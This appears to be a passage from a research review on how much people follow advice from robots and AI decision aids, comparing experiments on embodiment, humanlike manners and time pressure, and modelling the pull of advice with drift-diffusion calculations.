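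| Supposed partner | Average influence | Start of task | End of task | Partner's accuracy, as rated | Own accuracy, as rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Computer | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Human | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The start and end figures come from a statistical model, and the ratings are out of 10. The robot had significantly more influence than either of the others, which did not differ reliably from each other. For comparison, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* puts the usual average in studies of advice at about 0.3.

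All three groups gave their partner's estimates too little weight, and even the robot's got only 35%. If two estimates are unbiased and have independent errors, the best average weights each in inverse proportion to its variance, which is the average of its squared errors. The partner's errors were half as large as the participants' own, so its variance was a quarter of theirs and its estimates should have received about 80% of the weight.

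Holbrook's online participants followed a useless robot in most disagreements, while Zonca's participants moved only a third of the way towards a good robot's answers. A switch rate and a weight of advice are not directly comparable, but people's opinions of their own ability suggest why the results differ. Holbrook's participants thought the robot was clearly better at the task than they were. Zonca's thought they were slightly better than the robot, although their errors were twice as large as its errors. In both cases people seem to have acted on their beliefs about who was more competent, and without feedback those beliefs were wrong.

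The gap between the robot and the other partners was widest at the start. Zonca and colleagues infer that people began with high expectations of robots, which gradually affected them less as they saw more of their partner's answers. They found that the gap came mostly from people whose first estimate had been far from their partner's. Among these people, those paired with the robot still gave its answers considerable weight for the rest of the task, while those paired with a human or a computer gave their partner's answers much less. Perhaps the robot group took the early discrepancy to mean that they were wrong, while the others took it to mean that their partner was. But this analysis splits groups of 25 in half, so it is weak evidence.

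The groups also differed in more than the type of partner. Before the task, the robot group met iCub, which greeted them, followed their faces with its gaze and reached towards a tablet like theirs. The other groups never met their partner, and the computer group heard nothing about how the computer produced its answers. iCub's advantage may therefore have come from showing that it could see and point, or simply from the meeting. Zonca and colleagues also used data from two earlier studies, so the groups could have differed in other ways, although they were about equally accurate when working alone.

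People who rated the robot or computer as more competent relative to themselves let it influence them more, but there was no such link for the human partner. Zonca and colleagues suggest that politeness explains the difference. Participants believed that their partner would see their final answers, so they might have moved some way towards another person's estimate even when they thought it was poor. The result for machines agrees with Holbrook's interpretation of why people follow robots, though here too participants gave their ratings after the task.

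### Bodies, manners and likeability

In Holbrook's laboratory experiment, the robot's physical presence had no detectable effect on whether participants switched. The humanoid either stood two metres away or was projected at the same size, and participants rated the physical robot slightly more intelligent. With fewer than 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers also suggest that the robot was so humanlike in both forms that its physical presence added little.

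Earlier research on physical presence is inconsistent. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people were more likely to throw books in the bin when a robot suggested it in person than when the suggestion came from a screen. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), a robotic service table asked people to fill in a 300-question survey. They complied more when it was 95 centimetres tall than when it was 132, whereas people usually comply more with taller people. Both studies show that a robot's body can affect whether people do what it asks. Neither tested whether people changed their minds about a fact, so they are weak evidence about whether people take a robot's advice.

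Humanlike manners had a small effect in Holbrook's online experiment. Participants switched in 67.9% of disagreements with a talkative humanoid, 68.9% with a box-like machine that spoke in the same way, and 65.1% with the box-like machine that gave advice as text. Conversation seems to have mattered more than a human shape, but it added only about one switch in every thirty disagreements. In *More Isn't Always Better*, which used on-screen AI advisers, making the advisers more humanlike also didn't create enough conformity pressure to affect overall accuracy, though individuals differed.

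Holbrook and colleagues speculate that people under stress may be quicker to treat machines as humanlike and to trust them. Their task was demanding but not especially stressful, so it can't show whether this is true.

Humanlike manners may even reduce reliance. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes four experiments with AI agents by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In one, people answered trivia questions, saw an agent's answers and decided whether to change their own. The more humanlike they found the agent, the less often they changed their answers. In another, an AI voice advised people on moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant has charged too little. They liked the humanlike voice better but followed the robotic one's advice more.

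One of the other two experiments used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. People became less cooperative over time with a humanlike agent but not with a robotic one. The other used a driving simulation, the most realistic of the four experiments. People didn't consistently obey either agent, though the humanlike one was again less effective.

Scott-Sharoni explains this as automation bias, which here means a tendency to see machines as more objective than people. An agent that seems more human may lose some of that advantage. The university's account gives no sample or effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how large the difference was. The trivia result is also based on participants' own impressions, and people who found the agent humanlike may have differed in other ways.

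Scott-Sharoni's results conflict with Holbrook's on whether humanlike behaviour raises or lowers reliance, but neither supports using likeability to predict reliance. Holbrook's three online robots were about equally likeable, yet people followed the talkative ones slightly more. Scott-Sharoni's participants followed the agent they liked less. A friendly manner could make a robot more pleasant to work with without making a searcher any more likely to listen when it warns her away from a corridor.

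The kind of question may matter more than the robot's manner. A study by Paolo Riva and colleagues, covered in PsyPost's *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (2023), found that people conformed more to an AI on objective tasks and more to a human when interpreting images. This fits Zonca's finding that a robot outdid a human partner at judging lengths. Holbrook's task also had an objective answer, since the photograph had carried one of two symbols, though the decision to fire that followed was a moral one.

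When the advice is moral, people express more resistance. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants who had a robot adviser often questioned whether a machine could understand right and wrong. Even those who agreed with its advice tended to credit their own reasoning. But these were written comments, and people may follow a robot more than they admit. Scott-Sharoni's participants, after all, followed the robotic voice more than the humanlike one on moral questions too.

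## Does a time limit make people rely more on a machine's advice?

A time limit can make people follow a machine's advice more, but the increase may be small and doesn't always appear. Whether their decisions improve depends largely on how good the advice is. The experiments that varied the time allowed used on-screen decision aids, not physical robots.

### Drone operators in a hurry

The case that haste increases reliance began with a series of experiments by Stephen Rice, David Keller and others. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid, varying both the time allowed and the aid's reliability. People with less time were more likely to depend on the aid, which helped their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and hurt it when the aid was unreliable.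 This is what one would expect if haste makes people follow an aid more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

People often ignore good aids, and Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might stop them from doing so. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller. Operators with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid, and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried operators tended to follow it, and did as well as the aid or better. To do better, they must have overruled the aid in some of the cases where it was wrong.

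Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find, and found that time pressure helped less when they were easy. This makes sense because someone who can spot a target at a glance loses little accuracy by hurrying and gains little by following an aid. If hurrying cuts a searcher's accuracy from 98% to 96% and her robot is right 95% of the time, she should still prefer her own answer.

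People may also keep following an aid after the time pressure ends. In *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010) had 72 students complete two sessions, each either hurried or unhurried, with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Students who were hurried in the first session did just as well in the second, whether or not they were still hurried. The researchers conclude that these students had found that following the aid worked well, and kept doing it when they had time to overrule it.

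The habit was useful because the aid was still right 95% of the time in the second session. It could be harmful if the aid became less reliable, for example because soot covered a robot's heat sensor, but the experiment didn't test that.

The result also makes other experiments harder to interpret, because researchers often test the same people under both a short and a long time limit. If those who start with the short limit keep following the aid under the long one, the comparison will understate how much the time limit affects reliance.

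### Why accuracy is a poor guide to reliance

Several experiments on time pressure report how accurate people were, but not how often they followed the aid. A simple calculation shows why accuracy can mislead. Suppose a searcher is right at 85% of forks when she has time to listen and at 70% when she is hurried. When the robot disagrees with her, she switches to its answer in a certain share of cases, with no idea which of them she should switch in. Her final accuracy is then

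switch rate × robot's accuracy + (1 − switch rate) × her own accuracy.

| Searcher | With a robot that is right 95% of the time | With a robot that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, switch rate 0.4 | 89% | 75% |
| Hurried, switch rate 0.4 | 80% | 66% |
| Hurried, switch rate 0.8 | 90% | 62% |

If time pressure doubles a participant's switch rate, her accuracy hardly changes with the good robot but falls by 13 percentage points with the bad one. An experimenter who used only the good robot and recorded only accuracy would conclude that time pressure had almost no effect, even though it had doubled the participant's reliance.

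The opposite mistake is to infer that people are relying on an aid more than usual whenever it protects them from the effects of a deadline. If haste leaves her switch rate at 0.4, she loses 9 points with either robot, compared with the 15 she would lose working alone. Her loss is smaller because haste affects only the answers she supplies herself.

### Advice before or after a first look

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, cast doubt on the idea that time pressure can improve performance. In two laboratory experiments, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray of luggage. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid, and some had a less reliable one. The aid gave its advice before the inspection in the first experiment, and between the inspection and the final decision in the second.

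The shorter limit harmed performance with or without an aid when the advice came first, but harmed only the people working alone when the advice came afterwards. Neither experiment found an overall improvement under time pressure, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure only if its advice comes after the person's own assessment. This may be because the time limit applied to inspecting the X-ray, so later advice didn't compete with the inspection for attention, and people could use it to make up for an inspection they knew had been too short. But the two orders were tested in separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

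Later papers disagree about what these experiments show about reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites them as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) says that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. It also says that time pressure affected performance with or without an aid, but that was true only when the advice came first. Rieger and Manzey's main results are about performance, and as the searcher's example shows, performance alone can't show whether reliance rose or fell.

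In another pair of experiments, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people look for target letters in simulated medical images. Time pressure made people working alone worse at telling images with a target from images without one, but it did not do this to people with a highly reliable aid. People with the aid still did worse than the aid alone at every level of time pressure.

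People in these experiments searched less of the image when they were hurried, and also when they had an aid. Rieger and Manzey take this as a sign that participants followed the aid without checking it thoroughly. That is plausible, and would explain why hurrying did them no harm. But hurried people have to search less with or without an aid, so searching less isn't clear evidence that hurrying made them rely on the aid more.

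### An experiment with no sign of more reliance

The clearest evidence against a general effect comes from *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), which analysed results from 45 novices who searched X-rays of luggage for guns and knives. One group had ten seconds per bag and the other had five. Everyone did half the task alone and half with an aid that was right 85% of the time. The aid showed red for a threat or green for a safe bag before each X-ray appeared. People then used the mouse to move a small window over the image, revealing one part at a time.

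Average accuracy was 90.4% in the ten-second group and 83.7% in the five-second group. The aid didn't reliably help either group, and overall, people were slightly less accurate with it (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). If time pressure had made people depend more on the aid, the aid should have changed behaviour more in the five-second group than in the ten-second group. The researchers found no sign of this in accuracy, response times or the amount of the image that people searched.

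Accuracy alone is weak evidence of whether hurried people relied more on the aid, because they were right about as often as it was, and copying it more would have left their accuracy much the same. Their readiness to report a threat is better evidence. In each block of 60 bags, the aid raised eight false alarms and missed only one threat, so anyone who copied it more would have called more bags dangerous. People reported threats more readily when they had the aid, but the change was not detectably larger in the five-second group than in the ten-second group.

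People in the hurried group had good reason to rely more on the aid, but there is no evidence that they did. Sensitivity, the ability to tell dangerous bags from safe ones, was 2.81 for people given ten seconds, 1.96 for people given five, and 2.59 for the aid. The aid was therefore slightly worse than the unhurried group but clearly better than the hurried one.

With only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest increase in reliance. The researchers also counted a bag as declared safe if the person ran out of time, so some of the extra missed threats in the hurried group may have been unfinished searches.

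### Pathologists with a countdown

Rosbach and colleagues measured most directly how far time pressure moves people towards a machine's answer. In their study, pathology experts judged 20 images without the AI and the same 20 with it, with the ten-second countdown on half the images in each round. The experts' reliance on the AI averaged 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, on a scale where 1 means fully adopting the AI's estimate.

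The difference is statistically significant. Rosbach and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.005, meaning that if the countdown had no effect, chance would produce an increase at least this large about once in 200 such experiments. But they used a one-tailed test, which looks only for an increase. The usual two-tailed test would double the p-value to about 0.01. Their 2026 analysis of the same data used a two-tailed test and found averages of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, with a p-value of 0.017. These figures give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.11 for the increase, so the countdown probably raised the measure, but perhaps by very little.

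The researchers also sorted the experts into four bands by years of experience. Each step up was associated with a reduction of about 0.06 in the same measure, so a countdown made about as much difference as moving down one band, for example from 10–15 years to 5–10.

The advice may not account for all of the increase, because the measure also includes ordinary drift between an expert's two estimates. Suppose an expert first answers 40%, then sees the AI's estimate of 60% and ignores it. If her second estimate drifts by two points, to 42% or 38%, the measure is 0.10 or 0.08. If haste makes her less consistent and her estimate drifts by eight points, to 48% or 32%, the measure is 0.40 or 0.22. A countdown could therefore raise the measure without making anyone pay more attention to the AI.

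The 2026 analysis also used a regression to estimate how much the expert's first estimate and the AI's each contributed to the final one. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the first estimate's weight fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Greater reliance on the AI could explain this shift, but so could erratic first estimates. A rushed first estimate is a poorer record of what the expert thinks on seeing the image again, so it predicts the final estimate less well, and the regression may give the AI's estimate more weight as a result. The researchers also didn't report a test of whether the weights differed reliably between the two conditions.

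Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to make experts more prone to confirmation bias, which here means accepting wrong advice because it matches one's own error. They examined cases where the expert's two estimates and the AI's estimate were all too high or all too low. Each extra point of initial disagreement with the AI left the final answer about 0.65 points further from the AI's without the countdown and 0.56 points further with it. The researchers interpret this as weaker confirmation bias, but the same result would appear if hurried experts moved closer to the AI whatever it said. They also suggest that general reliance on the AI may have hidden the effect of confirmation bias.

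More reliance did not lead to more harmful changes of mind. A tissue sample needs at least 25% tumour cells for a common type of DNA test, so the 2026 analysis counted an estimate as correct if it was on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of 560 cases, experts moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI's, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and making one in 38. Of those 38 mistakes, 19 were made with the countdown and 19 without it.

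Mistakes made under the countdown were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made overreliance more severe. With 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, this gap could easily be due to chance.

The advice also did not clearly reduce the effect of time pressure on the experts' accuracy. The countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked alone, and from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had the AI. The increase was smaller with the AI, but not by a statistically significant amount.

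### Missile planners and drone pilots

People can also rely on a machine by asking for its help, which they may do more often when time is short. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, analysed how 16 people, mostly students, matched missiles to missions on a computer. They could do this by hand or ask the software for a plan, which would obey the basic rules but usually wasn't the best possible. In one scenario they had five minutes. In the other, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to replan.

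The odds of asking for more help were about twice as high in the scenario with new orders (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4). Overall performance did not differ significantly. The researchers attribute the extra requests to time pressure, because people had used the software about equally in the first three and a half minutes of both scenarios. But the new orders also gave people a second plan to make, and they might have asked for more help with it even without time pressure.

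Some participants didn't use the software at all. A few refused because they didn't know how it worked or thought they could do better by hand. Several said afterwards that they should have used it when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Time pressure can therefore also stop people from using help, especially if they haven't practised with it. The best performer in the hurried scenario asked the software for a new plan and then improved it by changing a pair of missiles.

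Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, who played drone pilots deciding whether to attack. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without AI advice. When given, the advice appeared after they had reviewed the situation. In some scenarios, the right choice was clearly to attack or clearly to hold back. In the rest, attacking would eliminate enemies but put civilians or infrastructure at risk, while holding back could endanger allied troops.

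Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly called for it, 2% of those that called for restraint, and 60% of the moral dilemmas. The researchers report that the type of scenario affected how often people attacked, but they report no such effect for any other factor, including time pressure and AI advice.

This doesn't show that participants ignored the AI, because the researchers didn't report how often they followed its recommendations. If the AI recommended attacking in some dilemmas and holding back in others, participants could have followed it every time without changing the overall share of attacks. In the clear cases, participants already chose correctly almost every time, so good advice could hardly improve their decisions.

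Participants felt less responsible for their decisions when they had the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it, and 73.3 with a 15-second limit and 70.8 with a four-second limit. In the moral dilemmas, the shorter limit lowered the average from 73.8 to 70.3. All of these differences were statistically significant, though small for a 200-point scale.

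Salatino and colleagues say that the drop in how responsible people felt under time pressure supports the idea that haste may lead to overreliance. But the figures for time pressure combine decisions made with and without AI advice, and people may feel less responsible for a hurried decision simply because they had no time to think. Feeling less responsible is concerning in itself, but it doesn't measure reliance.

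### Comparing the experiments

| Experiment | Task and aid | Time allowed | What happened with less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues, 2009 | Finding targets from a drone, with a reliable or unreliable aid | Less or more | More reliance, which helped with the reliable aid and hurt with the unreliable one |
| Rice and colleagues, 2010 | Finding targets, with a 95% reliable aid; 72 students | Two sessions, each hurried or unhurried | Good performance carried over to an unhurried second session |
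| Tunstall and Rice | Finding easy or hard targets, with an aid | Less or more | Less benefit when targets were easy |
| Rieger and Manzey | Luggage X-rays, with a more or less reliable aid | 4.5 or 9 seconds | Worse performance, except with advice after inspection |
| Rieger and Manzey | Finding letters in a simulated medical image, with a highly reliable aid | Less or more | Worse performance alone, but not with the aid |
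| Rieger and colleagues | Luggage X-rays, with an 85% reliable aid; 45 novices | 5 or 10 seconds | Lower accuracy and no sign of more reliance |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Estimating tumour cells, with an AI that was very accurate on about half the images; 28 experts | 10 seconds or no limit | Slightly closer to the AI's estimates |
| Boussemart and colleagues | Planning missile strikes, with software that gave workable plans; 16 people | 5 minutes, or 90 seconds to plan again | More requests for help and similar performance |
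| Salatino and colleagues | Deciding whether to attack, with or without AI advice; 36 cadets and officers | 4 or 15 seconds | Less sense of responsibility and no reported change in attacks |

Time pressure increased use of the machine in the 2009 drone task, the pathology study and the missile planning task, all of which measured that use directly. Rieger and colleagues looked for an increase indirectly and found none. The remaining experiments mainly measured performance or responsibility, so they are not evidence for or against a rise in reliance.

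Rieger and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Rice's partly because his experiments used much tighter limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. The response times in their study support this. When people had ten seconds and answered correctly in time, they took about three seconds to report a threat and about six and a half to declare a bag safe. A five-second limit therefore gave most people enough time to find a gun or knife, but not to search a safe bag as thoroughly as they would have liked, so it put them under real pressure for only about half the bags.

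Even ninety seconds was too short for some people planning a missile strike. Experimenters could make their results easier to compare by first measuring how long people take without a limit, then setting the limit as a share of that time.

Task difficulty and the quality of the aid also matter. Rieger and colleagues note that their task was fairly easy and their aid only moderately reliable, so it made sense for people not to depend on it too much. This fits Tunstall and Rice's finding that time pressure brings less benefit when targets are easy. But these factors don't fully explain the result, because the hurried group could have gained from relying on the aid more. They may not have realised how much the deadline had harmed their own performance. They saw their overall score after each block of 60 bags, but never the aid's score.

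Advice order may explain why Rieger and Manzey found that an aid protected people in one experiment but not in the other. It can't explain all the differences, though. In the drone-pilot experiment, the AI advice also came after people had reviewed the situation, and the researchers found no effect of time pressure on attacks with or without the advice.

People under time pressure may also become worse at judging which advice to accept. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people manage uncrewed vehicles with an automated aid. Salatino and colleagues report that participants caught fewer of the aid's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. A rise in reliance is much more worrying if people also become less selective, because more of their switches could then be mistakes even if the average switch rate stayed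 the same.

A physical robot that speaks could add a difficulty that these experiments avoided. People can take in a red or green signal on a screen almost instantly, but spoken advice takes time to hear. If a searcher has ten seconds to listen for knocking and the robot talks for four of them, its voice may drown out the knocking and leave her only six. She might then follow the robot because it had used up the time she needed to form her own opinion. To separate this from the effect of the deadline, an experimenter would have to vary the length of the robot's message as well as the time allowed.

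## Why would less time change the pull of advice?

A time limit could strengthen the pull of a robot's advice in three main ways. A hurried searcher may gather less evidence of her own, perhaps because she can listen at only one corridor, so the advice has less to compete with. She may lower her threshold and commit to a corridor on weaker evidence than she would normally demand. Or she may stop weighing evidence and adopt a simple rule of going where the robot says. If the robot is wrong, loud knocking from the other corridor can still change the mind of a searcher who has lowered her threshold, but not of one who is following the rule.

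### Building the model

In an evidence accumulation model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and then a choice is made. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) sets out the mathematics of a widely used version for choices between two options.

The searcher's evidence can be modelled as a point on a line. The point starts at zero, moves up when she hears something that favours the correct corridor, and moves down when she hears something that favours the wrong one. Its average upward speed is the drift, μ, which is higher when the knocking is clear. Noise also moves the point at random, since a creaking beam can sound like knocking. She takes the correct corridor if the point reaches the threshold at +a first, and the wrong one if it reaches the threshold at −a first. Moving the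 thresholds further apart gives the noise more time to average out, so she decides more slowly but more accurately.

The robot's advice can enter as a head start. Before she begins to listen, it shifts the starting point, x₀, towards the corridor the robot recommends. The shift is positive if the robot is right and negative if it is wrong. With the noise set to 1, the probability that she ends at the upper threshold is

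(1 − e^(−2μ(x₀+a))) / (1 − e^(−4μa)).

Suppose the drift is 0.8, the thresholds are at ±1.5, and wrong advice shifts the starting point to −0.3. The top of the fraction is 1 − e^(−1.92), or 0.853, and the bottom is 1 − e^(−4.8), or 0.992, so she is right 86% of the time. The wrong advice raises her error rate from 8% to 14%.

Suppose she is in a hurry and narrows the thresholds to ±0.6. Without advice she is wrong 28% of the time, and with wrong advice 55% of the time. The same shift of 0.3 now adds about 28 percentage points to her error rate instead of 6, although she trusts the robot no more than before. The effect is larger because the shift takes her half of the way to a threshold at 0.6, compared with a fifth of the way to one at 1.5.

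The table adds a searcher who keeps her wide thresholds but gathers evidence half as fast, and another who simply obeys the robot. Decision times are in seconds if the drift is per second.

| Searcher | Errors without advice | Errors with right advice | Errors with wrong advice | Average decision time without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried (μ = 0.8, a = 1.5) | 8% | 5% | 14% | 1.56 |
| Lower threshold (μ = 0.8, a = 0.6) | 28% | 11% | 55% | 0.33 |
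| Weaker evidence (μ = 0.4, a = 1.5) | 23% | 16% | 32% | 2.01 |
| Always obeys the robot | – | 0% | 100% | – |

Weaker evidence also increases the pull of wrong advice, but only from 6 points to 9, and it makes her slower. If a deadline then arrived before she reached either threshold, she would have to guess, and she might follow the robot's advice.

The pull is strongest when she has no evidence (a drift of zero). She then follows the advice 60% of the time with the wide thresholds and 75% with the narrow ones.

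A head start can be justified. Under the odds rule, a shift of 0.3 at this drift is the right size for a robot that is correct about 62% of the time, and it reduces her errors overall if the robot is correct more often than that. With a robot that is correct 80% of the time, the shift lowers her errors from 8% to 7% when she is unhurried and from 28% to 20% when she is hurried. If she always obeyed this robot, she would be wrong 20% of the time, which is about the same as her hurried error rate with the shift but nearly three times her unhurried rate.

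### Do hurried people settle for less evidence?

In their luggage experiment, Rieger and colleagues recorded how much of each X-ray people uncovered. They uncovered an average of 47% when the bag was safe and 27% when it held a threat, since finding a threat ended the search. This gap was 22.7 percentage points for people with ten seconds and 16.8 for people with five. The researchers conclude that hurried people declared bags safe on less evidence.

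People partly made up for the lack of time by searching faster. The hurried group uncovered 14.7% of the image per second, compared with 11.3% for the other group. But the hurried group also missed more threats, so they may have seen less in each part.

These figures can't show whether people lowered their threshold for deciding or ran out of time, because someone who stops halfway through a bag uncovers the same amount either way. Having the aid also made people stop sooner on safe bags, but time pressure didn't detectably increase this effect.

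Another result from the experiment looks more like the worked example. In each half of the session, 70% of the threats appeared in the same quarter of the image, so people could learn where to expect them. With ten seconds, people found threats equally well in any location, but with five seconds they were 4.8 points less accurate when the threat was somewhere unexpected. The expectation may have lowered accuracy by guiding where people looked first, though, rather than by changing how much evidence they needed.

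Stronger evidence for lower thresholds comes from experiments without an adviser. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022) had 99 people choose repeatedly online between four options with varying rewards. In some rounds they had 0.4 seconds for each choice, and in others as long as they liked. In the researchers' accumulation model, lower thresholds accounted for the faster choices under the time limit.

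### Does haste magnify a head start?

Chen and Krajbich (2018) tested this idea directly in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, again without an adviser. They had 102 people make 200 choices about dividing money with a stranger. One option always paid the chooser more, and the other split the money more equally. In one block people had to answer within two seconds, and in another they had to look at the options for ten seconds before answering.

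Under time pressure, selfish people became more selfish and generous people became more generous. Lower thresholds alone would not produce this pattern, because noise would determine more of the choices and move everyone closer to choosing each option half the time. Chen and Krajbich explain the pattern with a starting point that already leans towards each person's usual choice. That lean matters more when the thresholds are lower.

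Their results also suggest that people weren't just following a fixed rule such as "always take the money". Even with a two-second limit, people decided faster when they had a stronger preference between the two options. Someone following a fixed rule would have no reason to take longer when their preference was weak.

The experiment shows that haste can strengthen an initial leaning, but that leaning came from a habit of generosity, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot's advice would create one.

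### Does advice work as a head start?

Only one experiment here, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, both fitted such a model to AI advice and varied the time allowed. In *Under Pressure* (Van Rossum, 2025), 74 people judged patterns resembling QR codes, either with enough time or under time pressure. Some got advice from an AI and others from a human, and the advice was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The advice mainly shifted the starting point towards agreement, and this shift was stronger when the advice was more accurate and when people were under time pressure.

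This result resembles the worked example, but not in every detail. When people had enough time, they tended to go against the advice of the AI that was right 60% of the time, which was a mistake because 60% is better than a coin toss. Time pressure reduced this tendency, but it didn't make people rely more on the AI that was right 80% of the time. When the advice came from humans, time pressure increased agreement only with the more accurate adviser.

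If haste only lowered thresholds, it should strengthen a bias against the adviser as much as a bias towards it. A hurried searcher with a head start of 0.3 against her robot would be wrong 55% of the time when the robot was right. Van Rossum found that haste weakened the aversion, so haste must have changed the head start itself. Perhaps distrust takes time to affect a choice, because people have to remember that the adviser has let them down.

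The stronger shift towards agreement under time pressure is also ambiguous, because researchers often express the starting point as a share of the distance between the thresholds. On that scale, a fixed shift of 0.3 looks larger when the thresholds move closer together, even though the advice has the same effect on the starting point.

Peer-reviewed studies have fitted similar models to people's responses to machine advice, but without comparing time limits. In van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues' *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025), 46 people in each of two online experiments judged whether X-rays showed a broken bone. They saw advice labelled as coming from an AI or from people, and agreed or disagreed with it. Prompts to answer faster appeared at unpredictable moments, so that people would hurry without learning a deadline.

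People took slightly longer over advice from the AI, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. In the model, higher thresholds for AI advice account for this delay, and the researchers interpret those thresholds as caution. By the logic of the worked example, that caution should slightly weaken any head start the AI's advice has.

Van Maanen and colleagues also report a head start for agreeing with advice, whoever it came from. But they let the distance to each threshold depend on whether the advice was right, which people couldn't know before they looked at the X-ray. Agreement was the closer threshold in both experiments when the advice was wrong, but disagreement was closer in the second experiment when the advice was right. A true head start would be the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so these results are weak evidence that people had one.

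### A rival account

Advice may instead affect the evidence as it builds up. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues had 24 people judge whether pairs of aircraft would pass too close to each other. Each person made 2,400 decisions, with an eight-second limit on each, and had an on-screen aid for half of them. The aid was right 90% of the time. Accuracy was 89% without the aid, 94% when its advice was right and 73% when its advice was wrong.

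In their model, most of this came from inhibition. Advice to answer "conflict" slowed the build-up of evidence for "no conflict" but did little to speed up evidence for "conflict", so people still had to find some evidence for the recommended answer before they gave it. The researchers also tested a version in which advice changed the thresholds, which is mathematically equivalent to a head start, and found no support for it.

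Response times help distinguish the two accounts. In the worked example with wide thresholds, a correct answer takes 1.56 seconds on average without advice. A head start shortens this to about 1.3 seconds when the advice is right and lengthens it to about 1.8 seconds when the advice is wrong. In the aircraft task, wrong advice slowed correct answers from 2.02 to 2.48 seconds, but right advice didn't speed them up.

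On the rival account, haste hardly changes the pull of advice. Suppose wrong advice cuts the drift from 0.8 to 0.6 and leaves the starting point unchanged. With wide thresholds, errors rise from 8% to 14%, the same as with the head start. With narrow thresholds, they rise from 28% to 33%, whereas the head start raises them to 55%. An experimenter who counted errors only in unhurried people could not tell the two accounts apart.

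The aircraft experiment can't show how people use advice when they are rushed, because they usually answered in about two seconds and almost never reached the eight-second limit. Strickland and colleagues also warned them that the penalty for accepting wrong advice would be much larger than for rejecting right advice, which gave them a reason to resist the aid's influence.

Researchers could also compare fast and slow answers, with and without a deadline, to see whether people follow wrong advice mostly in their quickest answers. According to *Perceptual bias is reduced with longer reaction times during visual discrimination*, a moderate bias in the starting point almost disappears in answers slower than the median, because later evidence outweighs it. A bias in the drift persists because it affects the evidence for as long as the person keeps looking.

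Advice can give a head start only if it comes before the evidence, so the order of the two should matter too. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), time pressure increased overreliance on AI advice that people saw before making their own decision. The advice may have given them a head start, or they may have skipped their own analysis.

### Do people just follow the machine?

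Haste seems to push people towards simpler strategies. In the reward task, the odds of repeating the previous choice were about 40% higher in the hurried rounds, and people took less account of the reward that choice had just given. Wu and colleagues suggest that repeating a choice saves the effort of working out a new one. Following a robot could save effort in the same way, and a searcher who followed it at the last fork might do so again out of habit.

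But time pressure also made people less inclined to try uncertain options. When all four options had the same average reward, people with unlimited time favoured the one with the most variable rewards, but this preference faded under time pressure. A hurried searcher might therefore avoid an unfamiliar robot and miss the chance to learn how good it is.

In the conference paper *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, Kneeland and Houpt (2021) had people make quick judgements of length with a reliable but imperfect aid. Response times suggested that people used only one source of information for each judgement. Over the whole task, though, they used both the aid and their own eyes, so they may have followed the aid on some judgements and relied on their eyes for others.

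Such alternation is easy to mistake for a head start because both can produce the same error rate when the robot is wrong. If a hurried searcher obeyed the robot at a random 38% of forks and ignored it at the rest, she would make the wrong choice 55% of the time when the robot was wrong, as in the worked example. When the robot was right, she would make the wrong choice 17% of the time, compared with 11% for a searcher with a head start.

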